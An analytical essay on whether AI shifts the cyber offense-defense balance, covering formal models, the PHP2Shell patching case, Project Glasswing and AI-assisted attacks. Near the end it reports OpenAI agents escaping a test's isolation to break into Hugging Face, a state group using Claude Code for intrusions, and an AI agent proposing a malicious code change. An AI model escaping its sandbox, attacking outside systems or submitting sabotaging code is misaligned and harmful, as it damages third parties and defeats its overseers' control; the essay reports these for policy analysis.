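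A criminal willing to extort any hospital is close to the one-opening model, since he can look for the one with the worst security. So is a terrorist willing to attack any crowd. Stealing files from a well-run company is closer to the layered model, because the thief has to connect without triggering the firewall, install software without alerting the antivirus program, and copy the files out without anyone noticing unusual traffic. Lohn (2025) gives this example in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, but also describes an attack with few layers to pass. Heartbleed, a flaw in encryption software that many websites used, let attackers read other users' private information straight from the server.

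Miotti's remark that an attacker has to succeed only once describes the one-opening model. *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an update to an expert review of AI risks, makes a similar point but adds that attackers often have to take several steps, each of which gives defenders a chance to notice them.

Many attackers face both models at once. As Lohn puts it, they have to beat every defence in a campaign, but they can keep starting new campaigns until one works. If each campaign has to pass four layers that each stop half of all attempts, ten independent campaigns have about a 48% chance of producing at least one success. Defenders can cancel that tenfold increase in attempts by adding three or four more layers of the same quality, provided the new layers are independent of the old ones. This is encouraging if AI makes attacks far more numerous.

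Layers of defense are often not independent. If four layers that would each stop half of attacks all use the same AI model, and a trick that fools one fools the rest, the attacker's chance of success is 50%, rather than the 6% it would be if the layers were independent. In the same way, a thousand copies of a model can all miss the same forged invoice. Lohn warns that a weakness in a popular AI defender could expose many targets at once. He adds that the internet already depends on a few operating systems, cloud companies and antivirus providers, and that people could reduce the problem by instructing AI systems to vary their methods.

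In the one-opening model, shared weaknesses make breaches less likely but larger. If all 1,000 computers run the same program, and there is a 0.1% chance that the program has a flaw, the chance of a breach is 0.1%, compared with 63% if each computer independently had a 0.1% chance of a flaw. But if the shared program has a flaw, all 1,000 computers are open at once. The average number of open computers is one in both cases. A company with good backups might prefer a rare disaster to frequent small breaches, but a country whose power stations all run that program probably wouldn't.

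Repeated attempts aren't independent either. A failed attack may make the next one harder by revealing the attacker's methods to defenders, or the attacker may learn from it what to change.

### The weakest defender and the best one

The economist Jack Hirshleifer showed in 1983 that the protection a group gets from its members' efforts depends on how those efforts combine. He imagined an island where each landowner builds the stretch of sea wall along his land. The sea comes in over the lowest stretch, so if nine owners build walls three metres high and the tenth builds one metre, everyone has one metre of protection. The nine could double their walls without making anybody safer. Hirshleifer called this kind of protection a weakest-link public good. It is public because everyone shares it, whether or not they contributed.

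He contrasted it with a best-shot public good, for which only the largest contribution matters. If several anti-missile batteries fire at one incoming missile, a single hit saves the city, even if all the others miss.

Altman's phrase "collective force of humanity" suggests that everyone's efforts add up, as they do when people fill sandbags or donate to a hospital. A large majority of well-meaning people also has an advantage when the outcome depends on the single best effort (a best-shot good), because it is more likely to include somebody very capable. When the outcome depends on the weakest effort (a weakest-link good), the majority's strength protects people only if the majority uses it to help the weakest member.

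Finding a software flaw and writing the repair is a best-shot task, because one company can do it for everyone. Installing the repair is closer to a weakest-link task when one neglected machine gives access to a whole network. Lohn says that writing repairs has historically been less of a problem than installing them, which often takes much longer. Updates can force machines to restart or make them crash. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed machines and grounded airlines. AI that writes repairs faster speeds up the step that was already quick, and Lohn sees more to gain from using AI to test updates so that organisations are willing to install them.

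Some organisations can't keep up with attackers, whatever defensive tools exist. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) describes "trailing-edge" organisations, which have little money and run old systems. They face attackers with better tools but can't adopt AI defences themselves. The paper applies the same reasoning to countries that can't get the best models because of their price, poor infrastructure or another government's export controls. Poor defences at a clinic mainly endanger its own patients, but an attacker who breaks into a software supplier with 1,000 customers can get into all of them.

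Hirshleifer's distinction also matters for who pays. People have less reason to free-ride on a sea wall than on missile defence, because an owner who lets his own stretch crumble floods himself as well. But an owner who can't afford a wall won't build one, so his richer neighbours would gain more by paying for his wall than by raising their own.

### When both sides become stronger

If everyone gets better AI, the ratio between defenders' strength and attackers' strength could stay the same, but the result of an attack can still change. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) shows this by treating the attacker's expected success as a function F(A, D) of what the attacker invests (A) and what the defender invests (D), and examining how it changes as both grow.

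One of their models concerns zero-days, which are software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defender doesn't. A program has N flaws, both sides search at random, and each unit of effort finds one flaw. The attacker finds A flaws, but the defender has already found a fraction D/N of them, so the attacker can expect to have A × (N − D)/N zero-days. For a program with 100 flaws, the formula gives these results:

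| Flaws the defender finds | Zero-days for an equally strong attacker | Zero-days for an attacker a tenth as strong |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 0.9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0 |

More investment by both sides helps the attacker until the defender has found half of the flaws, and after that it helps the defender. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling, or OD-scaling.

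A defender who is ten times stronger than the attacker leaves the attacker a tenth as many zero-days at every level of investment, but those may still be enough to cause harm. If the defender has found 50 of 100 flaws and the attacker finds five at random, there is about a 97% chance that at least one of the five is new to the defender. Lohn gives a more extreme example, in which a superior defensive AI fixes a million weaknesses and an inferior attacking AI tries only a thousand. If both draw at random from two million weaknesses, about 500 of the attacker's thousand will still work. The defender would have to fix more than 99.9% of all weaknesses for the attacker to expect fewer than one of the thousand to work.

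These results depend heavily on the search being random. Lohn also considers a case where the better AI finds everything the weaker one can, which would leave the attacker with no flaws to exploit. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise found that the defender gains when both sides tend to find the same flaws, and they thought this might happen more often with automated tools than with human searchers. Defenders therefore benefit from having tools similar to the attacker's, but they are worse off if their own layers of defence are all alike.

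Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of an invasion shows the same pattern. An attacker can cross a border at ten places, and each side can use at most one unit of troops at each place. Only the attacking troops in excess of twice the defending force at a place get through. The defender spreads his troops evenly, while the attacker concentrates his at a few places. If each side has one unit in total, 0.8 of a unit gets through. With three units each, 1.2 get through, and with five units each, none do. Garfinkel and Dafoe compare this to France's Maginot Line, a chain of fortifications that did not cover the Belgian border, partly because of the cost. They think France could plausibly have fared much better in 1940 if both sides had had twice the resources.

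Defenders eventually benefit from growth if they can cover every route of attack and if full coverage of a route stops any attack along it. Missile defence probably fails the first condition, because interceptors get in one another's way long before they fill the sky. Suppose defenders fire two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor has an 80% chance of hitting. Then 4% of the missiles get through, or 4 out of 100 and 40 out of 1,000. As in the layered model, with each interceptor as a layer, the defences can stop the same share of attacks and still allow ten times as much harm when there are ten times as many missiles. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be able to fill the space around a target because drones can hover and coordinate, but they consider this far from certain.

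In the software model, the defender eventually finds every flaw because nobody adds new ones. In practice, programmers add them all the time, and Lohn expects AI to increase the amount of code that defenders have to protect. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that the advantage would move decisively to defenders if their tools found a large majority of flaws faster than new ones appeared. Nobody knows how close defenders are to that point, because undiscovered flaws can't be counted. Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, offers some encouragement, because early access to a leading model helped defenders find and fix flaws before attackers used them.

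Defenders also have to use the tools that attackers use. *A Queueing-Theoretic Framework for Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) compares a case where AI makes both sides four times as effective with one where it helps only attackers. Successful attacks rise disproportionately in the second case. The inputs are illustrative, but the second case may be more realistic for organisations that are slow to adopt new tools.

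### How AI changes the contest over computers

Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, collected nine arguments that cyber conflict favours defenders and nine that it favours attackers, then considered how AI might change each. He concluded that AI will strengthen some of these advantages and weaken others, so there is no general answer to whether it favours attackers or defenders. He calls his assessments preliminary.

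One argument supports Zuckerberg's point about compute, but only in some situations. Defenders can run large models on their own networks, but an attacker who has broken in can't do so without someone noticing, and he risks discovery if he sends large amounts of data to his own machines. Defenders may therefore have much better AI than he does during an intrusion. They don't have this advantage when an attacker studies publicly available source code on his own machines.

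AI could also spread expertise more evenly. Large companies employ teams of specialists, while most other organisations, including much of a country's essential infrastructure, have weaker protection. If everyone had expert-level AI, a small water company might defend itself as well as a large bank. Lohn sees a problem even then, because specialists commonly believe that the best attackers can get into any target given enough time, and expert AI would create many more of these attackers. They would run out of options only if defenders fixed most of the flaws or built systems they could prove secure.

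Attackers can accept failures that defenders can't. A hospital, for example, has to keep its computers running while it repairs them. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that defenders in critical sectors are slow to adopt AI tools because there are no standard methods of quality assurance for them. It describes the balance between attack and defence as uncertain and partly dependent on choices about research funding, access to models and standards for using them. In live contests between AI agents, *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no significant difference between attack and defence when defenders also had to keep their services running.

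Defenders can also limit the damage without defeating the attacker. Lohn's examples are backups, paper ballots and keeping nuclear weapons off the internet. If an organisation can't protect a service well enough, it can stop offering it. This is a big advantage over defending against disease, because people can vote on paper indefinitely but can't avoid breathing the same air for long.

Corsi and colleagues propose six factors that determine whether an AI system mostly threatens or protects society: what it can do, who can use it, how easily people can modify it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has, and the society it enters. They don't say how much each factor matters, so the list can't be used to predict whether a system will do more to threaten or protect society. It does help explain what changes when a company publishes a model's weights. Anyone can then modify the model, pass it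 on and remove its safeguards, so whether the public ends up safer depends mainly on what the model can do and how well society has prepared.

### Technologies that may allow no adequate defence

*The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Bostrom, 2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls drawn so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning harmful or mixed. The paper suggests that the urn may also contain a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it.

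In Nick Bostrom's thought experiment "easy nukes", physics turned out differently, and anyone can make a nuclear bomb by passing an electric current through metal placed between sheets of glass. Real bombs need highly enriched uranium or plutonium, which are very hard to make. This difficulty is a fact about nature that nobody chose, and physicists could not have known about it before they worked out how a bomb could function.

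Suppose one person in a million would destroy a city in a given year if doing so were easy. In a population of eight billion, 8,000 cities would be destroyed each year. If the police stopped 99% of these people, the rest would still destroy 80 cities a year, and if the police stopped 99.99%, about four every five years. Everyone else could be good, and together much stronger than the attackers, and still be unable to prevent this.

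According to Bostrom's hypothesis, at some level of technology civilisation will almost certainly be destroyed unless governments introduce preventive policing or global governance on an unprecedented scale. He argues that the defences people normally rely on, including punishment after an attack, would fail, but he doesn't claim that every form of defence would be impossible. In Aeon's *None of our technologies has managed to destroy humanity yet*, he and Matthew van der Merwe treat the truth of the hypothesis as an open question, though they think it would be unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

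Bostrom's examples also include amateur biology that lets anyone with basic training kill millions, and weapons that give a decisive advantage to whichever state strikes first. Such a weapon could leave a country unable to respond even if it was as strong as its attacker before the attack.

The hypothesis is about technology in general, so it could be true even if AI itself is a grey ball. But the counter-action argument needs a reason to think that AI is not a black ball and won't help people draw one from another field. Observing that most people are good does not provide such a reason.

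The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, that he had yet to see a data series showing that small groups can do more and more damage with guns, poison, germs, hacking or any of the other usual examples. He also worried that people make bad policy when they reason from extreme, very unlikely cases. This is a serious objection to constant surveillance of everyone, which would be a terrible sacrifice for protection against a weapon that may never exist. It is a weaker objection to less burdensome precautions, such as checking a model for dangerous capabilities before publishing it.

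A commenter on a forum post also titled *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* thought Bostrom's urn metaphor makes disaster look more inevitable than it is, but acknowledged that Bostrom doesn't call it inevitable. People have some influence over which inventions come first, so they could try to develop a defence before the weapon it's meant to stop.

### Whether past stability is reassuring

Some people doubt that AI will greatly change the balance between attack and defence, because earlier technologies don't seem to have done so. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-millionfold since the 1970s, yet hackers haven't made the internet unusable. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper without a noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people who die in war each year varied widely between 1400 and 2013 but had almost no long-run trend. This may be because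 attackers have to defend themselves too. A hacker needs secure computers and an invader has to hold the land he takes, so a technology that makes attacking easier also makes attackers easier to attack.

This record is good evidence against assuming that every powerful new tool will lead to disaster. It's weaker evidence that the balance has stayed the same, because deaths and successful attacks don't measure it. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory compared with the cost of the defender's forces. That ratio can change greatly while the number of deaths stays the same, since governments decide how many people to send and when to give up. Garfinkel and Dafoe mention the common view that machine guns and barbed wire moved the balance in Europe significantly towards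 defence before the First World War, which still killed millions.

Harm may not rise steadily as attacking gets easier. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states and finds that an intermediate advantage for attackers is the worst case. States then have to spend heavily to deter attacks, and the wars that happen are large. When attackers have a big advantage, wars are likely but tend to be shorter and less destructive. Someone who looked only at the damage in this model could therefore mistake a large change in the balance for a small one.

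People also adapt in ways that hide the change. Shops and banks moved their business online only after good encryption became available, so their losses today can't show how bad things would have been without it. Encryption moved the balance a long way, because a private individual can now download software that no government is known to be able to break. This supports the defenders' optimism but contradicts the idea that technology does not change the balance.

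The historical record is least informative about rare disasters. If 1% of major inventions destroyed the civilisation that made them, a civilisation would still have a 37% chance of surviving its first 100. It would then have a 63% chance of being destroyed by one of the next 100. The record also makes invention look safer than it is, because only civilisations that have survived can study their own history.

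### Whether strength in one domain makes up for weakness in another

Defenders can make up for a weak defence in one area with a strong one in another. Cannons could knock down castle walls, for example, but an invading army still had to feed itself, cross rivers and control the people it conquered.

Strong defense in one domain can make up for weak defense in another only if an attacker has to succeed in both. Suppose a terrorist has a 10% chance of defeating a laboratory's computer security and a 90% chance of spreading a disease once he has it. If he must first steal the disease's design from the laboratory, his chance of success is 9%, and good computer security largely makes up for poor protection against disease. If he can either cause a disaster by hacking or make the disease without stealing anything, his chance of causing at least one disaster is 91%, because computer security does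 very little to protect people from the disease.

A defender's strength elsewhere can also prevent harm by deterring attacks. Governments have no reliable way to stop a large nuclear missile attack, but they can threaten to retaliate, which gives other governments a strong reason not to launch one. The same threat would do little in the world of easy nukes, because an attacker might have no country to retaliate against. Defenders would have to stop him earlier, by controlling materials or by having police find him while he is still preparing.

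## Evidence from computer security

Companies, volunteers and governments routinely protect strangers' computers. When somebody finds a flaw in a program, its developers can fix it for all its users. The strength of a well-meaning majority should therefore be at least as likely to protect people in computer security as in any other field.

### One flaw, from discovery to repair

The security company Wiz estimates that about 70% of the world's websites run on PHP, a free programming language. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released fixes for two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker take control of a web server without a password.

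PHP's developers had known about the underlying weakness since 2024. According to Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026), they weren't concerned about it at first, and then debated how to fix it without breaking other people's extensions. The PHP Foundation, which maintains the language, has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors. It has since admitted mistakes in managing the problem.

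In the summer of 2026, the Californian security firm Calif examined PHP with OpenAI's models at the Foundation's request. According to Calif's own chronology, reported in OKdiario's *Escondidos más de una década en el lenguaje* (2026), one of the firm's researchers found several ways to attack PHP on 1 August and told the developers on 11 August. Wiz, working separately and also with AI, found the first flaw on 19 August.

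Two teams found the same decade-old flaw within 18 days of each other, and a criminal with similar tools might have found it too. But Garfinkel and Dafoe thought this kind of overlap would help defenders, since fixing a flaw is more useful when attackers and defenders tend to find the same ones.

The repair took two months because it required major changes to PHP's core, as Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026) explains. During that time, the group that knew about the flaws gave the repairs to the organisations that package PHP for Linux systems, according to Help Net Security's *PHP2Shell* (2026). OpenAI and its partners also briefed American and foreign governments, as MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws* (2026) reports. Cloudflare, which filters traffic for many websites, switched on protective rules for both paying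 and non-paying customers about nine hours before the announcement. The developers had planned to publish on 22 October but did so a day earlier because somebody had already disclosed the flaws.

Up to this point, the response was close to the best case for the counter-action argument. Competing companies had worked with a tiny non-profit to produce a free repair before anyone is known to have done serious damage. But the repair could protect only the computers on which people installed it.

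### Who installs the repair

IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* tracked 87,865 websites that used supported versions of PHP and did not yet show the patch on 22 October. Some were on networks where a hosting company updates PHP for its customers. Others were on rented cloud servers, where each website's owner has to install updates.

| Who installs updates | Sites showing the repair after two days | After two weeks |
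|---|---|---|
| The hosting company | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The server's owner | 12.5% | 22.7% |

Both groups could get the same repair for free on the same day. The owners of two-thirds of the cloud sites had been neglecting updates since long before PHP2Shell, and their sites were already at least four releases behind. Fewer than a fifth of those sites showed the repair two weeks after it became available.

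The true figure for cloud servers may be somewhat higher, because some Linux systems patch PHP without changing the version number that IPinfo reads. These patches could hardly explain a gap of more than 70 percentage points, especially since IPinfo excluded versions with a Linux distribution's label.

Censys, a company that scans the internet, saw about 4.3 million PHP services move to a repaired version on each of 22 and 23 October, according to Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026). IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that the daily number had fallen to about 346,000 by the morning of 26 October, and that 32.4 million services still seemed vulnerable. Only about 8.8 million of these could update to a finished release. Most of the others ran older versions that the developers no longer support, which are harder to repair. Their owners had to apply source code by hand,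 get a repair from a Linux supplier, or move to a newer version of PHP. These counts are rough because more than half of all PHP services hide their version.

PHP also runs inside old routers, storage devices and office equipment, whose owners may not know it is there. A computer forensics expert quoted by Help Net Security expected that many of these installations would never be fixed.

Owners sometimes have good reasons to delay an update, because it changes a system that works. In November 2026 the US Director of National Intelligence said that patching had kept some systems from restarting during an outage of the National Security Agency's internal network. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre urged organisations to consider disconnecting whatever they couldn't repair at once. The British government took 32 services offline, largely as a precaution, according to The Vanguard USA's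 *PHP2Shell* (2026). Disconnecting a service protects the computers, but people who need the service lose it for a while.

### How much time defenders have

Attackers can study a published repair to learn what flaw it fixes, so organisations need to install it before attackers exploit the flaw. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, estimated that attackers took an average of 63 days after a repair's release to start exploiting the flaw in 2018 and 2019, but only five days in 2023. Verizon's 2025 report on data breaches found that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and completely fixed only about 54% of them. The two companies studied different flaws, so their figures aren't directly comparable, but many organisations are clearly slower than the attackers.

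Some attackers tried to exploit PHP2Shell before the repair came out. Amazon, which runs decoy servers to attract attacks, recorded the first attempts on 17 October, four days before the release (Arghire, 2026, *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*). It could not tell how the attacker had learned of the flaws. After the announcement, Cloudflare saw tens of thousands of attempts in 45 minutes and soon millions. Even updating within an hour would have been too late to stop an attacker who already knew of the flaws.

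The attempted attacks did little known damage. The PHP Foundation had seen no successful attack by 24 October. Entrevue's *PHP Vulnerabilities* (2026) later reported that hackers linked to China had taken over 25 servers in four countries. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks withdrew a claim that attackers had used the flaws to enter a European government's systems, because they could not confirm it.

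The response deserves some of the credit, including Cloudflare's rules and the rush to update in the first two days. But Adrian Sanabria, who follows such incidents, thought defenders had been lucky. The flaws were very hard to exploit, the public attack programs he knew of didn't work, and the researchers who had working ones kept them private. He expected somebody else to write a working one eventually. If the flaws had been easier to exploit, there would probably have been many more victims despite the same response.

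### Earlier joint responses

Defenders have sometimes contained an attack without fixing the vulnerable computers. The Conficker worm, a program that copied itself between Windows computers, appeared in November 2008, about a month after Microsoft released a fix for the flaw it exploited. It infected millions of machines, which checked a changing list of web addresses for instructions. In February 2009, Microsoft, security companies, researchers and the organisations that manage internet addresses formed the Conficker Working Group to register those addresses before the worm's author could.

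The list started at 250 addresses a day. A later version of the worm raised the number to 50,000, spread over about 110 internet domains, most of them national, and the group persuaded registries around the world to help block them. The group's own review concluded that it had kept the author from controlling the infected machines but had failed to get them cleaned. Cleaning them meant reaching millions of owners, which was harder than coordinating a few hundred experts. Millions of computers still carried the worm more than a year later.

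In May 2017, one person stopped most of the spread of WannaCry, a worm that locked people's files and demanded payment. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, noticed that the worm tried to contact an unregistered web address, so he registered it. Doing so stopped the worm, though he had not known it would. He acted on the day the attack began, but the worm had already spread around the world. It infected an estimated total of more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and England's health service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Microsoft had published a patch two months earlier.

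Hutchins protected a very large number of people for the price of a web address, a clear example of a best-shot good. His success is weak evidence that someone will do this again, because it worked only because of a feature the worm's creators had left in their program.

In February 2024, police forces from ten countries cooperated against LockBit, a gang that rented its file-locking software ("ransomware") to other criminals. They seized its servers, froze cryptocurrency accounts and made two arrests. LockBit had a new website within a week, but Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency, estimated that payments to the gang fell by about 79% in the second half of the year. It also estimated that total ransomware payments fell by 35%, from $1.25 billion in 2023 to $814 million in 2024. The police operation doesn't account for the whole decline, because more victims were also refusing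 to pay.

Chainalysis later raised its 2024 figure to about $890 million and put 2025 at about $820 million, so income stayed down even though gangs claimed about 50% more victims in 2025. LockBit had been active for about four years before the police operation. According to the US Justice Department, it had by then attacked more than 2,000 victims and collected over $120 million. That history fits the weaker claim, that others eventually stop the harmful actor, much better than the stronger one.

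### Finding flaws faster than people repair them

In April 2026 Anthropic began a large experiment in giving defenders the better tools first. It had trained a model, Claude Mythos Preview, that it considered better than all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public and gave it, through Project Glasswing, to companies such as Apple, Google and Microsoft and to the Linux Foundation, so that they could secure important software (Anthropic, 2026). The project started with about 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 organisations in June (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

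Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first month. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older model.

Anthropic also searched open-source programs that it doesn't maintain. There the work slowed at every step after discovery, as the dashboard that Anthropic (2026) publishes makes clear:

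| Stage | Flaws by 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Claude identifies a possible flaw | 37,966 |
| An outside security firm reviews it | 6,376 |
| The firm confirms it | 6,009 |
| Maintainers receive a report | 5,087 |
| Maintainers reply | 3,635 |
| Maintainers release a repair | 629 |

Anthropic sent many reports without outside review, partly because some maintainers asked for this. About one in eight reported flaws had a patch. More patches were probably coming, since many reports were recent. But a released patch still has to reach users' computers, and the dashboard doesn't measure that.

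Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck considers the project a failure so far. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) points out that Anthropic's public ledger of individual flaws marked only 217 as fixed in November, 15 more than in September, although Claude had found nearly 12,000 more possible flaws. However, the ledger seems to undercount repairs. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 in September, according to Garrity's *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026). By that measure, maintainers released about 200 more in two months, which is still slow compared with the discoveries.

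Garrity also found that attackers had used only two of the 442 published flaws that he could credit to Anthropic. He takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. It could equally mean that defenders repaired the flaws in time, or that criminals had easier ways to break in. His most worrying figure is the number of ledger entries marked as duplicates, which rose from two to 1,670 between September and November. Other people are finding the same flaws while the reports are pending, and some of them may intend to exploit them.

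People disagree about the quality of the reports too. In October Anthropic began offering open-source projects automatic scans whose results no person checks first. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) explains that human checking had become the bottleneck. Help Net Security's *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (2026) reports that in a trial of 97 serious findings, professional testers judged 85 fit to report, 11 genuine but already known or repeated, and one invalid. A manager at OpenSSL, which makes widely used encryption software, said the reports were as good as people's and sometimes better. But the maintainers of curl, a program for transferring data, rejected 19 of 34 published reports as not being security flaws, confirmed six as minor and had yet to assess nine.

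Even a good vulnerability report takes maintainers time to handle. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that OpenSSL's security inbox went from about nine messages a month to about 70. It also reports that Linus Torvalds, the founder of Linux, complained that different researchers were using the same AI tools to report the same flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Tom's Hardware's *Nearly half of critical open-source software relies on just one or two* describes a list of 23 critical projects, 11 of which have only one or two maintainers. Companies worth billions are free-riding on software that a few volunteers repair in their spare time.

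Some of those companies have started to pay. Infosecurity Magazine counts at least five new coalitions to secure open-source software since May 2026, and the American government launched a programme called Gold Eagle in July to coordinate repairs. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026). These efforts are too new to judge, but they address the right problem, which is a shortage of people who can check and repair flaws.

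Organisations repair flaws faster when they own the code they scan. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used it to repair over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Anthropic says this was faster than open-source repair largely because the businesses were repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers. More intelligence seems to help most when the person who has it can also make the change.

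### Catching attackers who use AI

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming tool, and traced it to a group it named GTG-1002. Anthropic believed with high confidence that the group was working for the Chinese state. The group had used Claude against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI did 80 to 90% of the work. Over the ten days after it noticed the activity, Anthropic closed the accounts, warned the affected organisations and informed the authorities.

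Anthropic's account is the main evidence for this, and security researchers complained that it gave few technical details they could check. If the account is accurate, the response ended the campaign but came too late for the first victims. The response also depended on the attackers using a monitored service. They could have run an open-weight model on their own computers, and presumably chose Claude because it was better at the work. As open-weight models improve, attackers will have less reason to risk being detected.

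Models have become much better at this work since then. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests advanced models on "cyber ranges", simulated networks that a model tries to take over. In April 2026, AISI reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step attack in three of ten attempts. AISI had estimated that the attack would take a person about 20 hours, and no earlier model had completed it. In May, Anthropic reported that the model had solved both of AISI's ranges.

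AISI warned that its ranges had no active defenders and did not penalise a model for setting off alarms. The results therefore don't show that Mythos Preview could defeat a well-run bank's defences. They are more informative about organisations where nobody monitors alarms.

Defenders can also use these models against human criminals. At one bank in Project Glasswing, a criminal had taken over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls to get a $1.5 million transfer approved. Mythos Preview helped the bank detect the fraud and stop the payment. LeCun's "good AI" slogan describes this kind of case, although here the bank had a model that the criminal could not get.

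The victim of an attack may also notice it before the company whose AI is responsible. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, OpenAI's own agents, which were supposed to be isolated in a test, broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Nobody had misused the agents, but the response is still informative. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, OpenAI discovered only on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face used widely available open models to fix its weaknesses, according to Zuckerberg's essay for Meta.

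OpenAI had complete access to the agents and still took about a week to connect them with the attack, which is a reason not to rely on developers to watch their own systems. The incident also shows a use for open models, which a company can run in an emergency without asking a competitor for access. But Hugging Face knows more about open models than almost anyone, so a hospital in the same position might have accomplished much less with them.

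In another case, which AISI described in August 2026, an open-source maintainer read a malicious code change proposed by an AI agent and rejected it before it did any harm. Maintainers are a small group, and they are also receiving more and more AI-written reports. If this leaves them less time to review each change, they will probably let more bad ones through.

### Organisations that attackers used to ignore

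Many organisations have survived with poor security because nobody competent bothered to attack them. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, argue that the number of cyberattacks has so far depended on the supply of skilled attackers, and that there have always been far more vulnerable targets than attackers. Many people with the right skills took well-paid jobs in software, and fear of prison discouraged others.

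Suppose breaking into a small clinic's computers takes $5,000 worth of a skilled criminal's time and brings in $2,000 on average. A criminal who wants money will leave the clinic alone. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the clinic becomes worth attacking, even though its defences haven't changed.

Clinics like this are trailing-edge organisations, and Murphy and Stone's evidence suggests there are a great many. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication (which requires a second proof of identity besides the password), and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. Most businesses could have adopted these ordinary defences years earlier but had not, perhaps because they didn't expect an attack.

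Companies tend to spend much more on security after a successful attack, so this kind of counter-action begins only after someone has been harmed. Murphy and Stone expect the same pattern with AI, with many trailing-edge organisations improving only after substantial damage. They also note that investigators often identify attackers by human habits, such as reusing the same tools. An attack carried out mostly by AI may leave fewer of these traces, which would also weaken deterrence.

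In *To defend against malicious AI*, Ali Nouri (2025) is more hopeful about defensive AI, which he compares to an immune system that learns what normal activity looks like and reacts to anything unusual before people notice. Banks already stop fraudulent payments this way within milliseconds. But Nouri doesn't expect defensive AI to spread by itself. He thinks small utilities, schools and local governments will need simple tools that have already been tested, and public money to help install them.

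The workload is growing too. In October and November 2026, the US National Vulnerability Database published more than 17,000 new flaws a month, about four times the 2025 monthly average, according to IPinfo. Most won't affect a given clinic, but someone still has to work out which ones are relevant.

### Whether wide access makes systems more secure

In the Meta essay, Zuckerberg predicts that wide access will make systems more secure. He cites open-source software, which he says has proved more secure because more people can find its flaws, strengthen it and upgrade easily.

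PHP is a mixed example for Zuckerberg's view that wide access puts more people to work finding flaws. Its code has long been open to anyone, yet PHP2Shell remained in it for over a decade. Once researchers had good enough tools, the open code let two teams find the flaw independently. Calif's researcher said he had used no special models and only tools available to anyone. This supports Zuckerberg's view, but it also means that an attacker could have used the same tools.

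The comparison with open-source software has a more basic weakness. When volunteers find a flaw in a public program, they can repair it, and everyone who updates is safer. But a public AI model that helps someone attack a hospital is doing what its user asked, so volunteers have nothing to repair in the model. They have to repair the hospital's software instead, and the hospital has to install the repair.

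Upgrading has been the weakest part of the process. The repair was free and very widely available, but after two weeks fewer than a quarter of the self-managed sites in IPinfo's sample showed it. Almost all the sites managed by hosting companies had it within two days, because the companies didn't wait for their customers to act. In this case, a few firms looking after many people's computers did much better than individuals looking after their own. This fits poorly with an essay about putting power in individuals' hands.

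Zuckerberg could answer that superintelligent AI would do for every owner what a good hosting company does for its customers. If an AI could test an update, install it overnight and undo it when something broke, even a clinic with no technical staff might keep its systems up to date. This is the best argument for his prediction, and it fits Lohn's view that AI could do a lot of good by testing updates. Nobody has yet shown it working across millions of neglected computers, and owners would have to let an AI change systems they have been afraid to touch.

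Project Glasswing tested restricted access, so it isn't direct evidence of what wide access would have done. But defenders had Mythos Preview before the public and still had repairs for only about an eighth of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone in April, maintainers would probably have received more reports, and attackers could have searched for the flaws maintainers had not yet addressed. Some businesses would also have repaired their own code sooner. It is hard to say which effect would have been larger, but the backlog makes an early public release look risky even in a field where defenders have free repairs, experienced volunteers and decades of practice.

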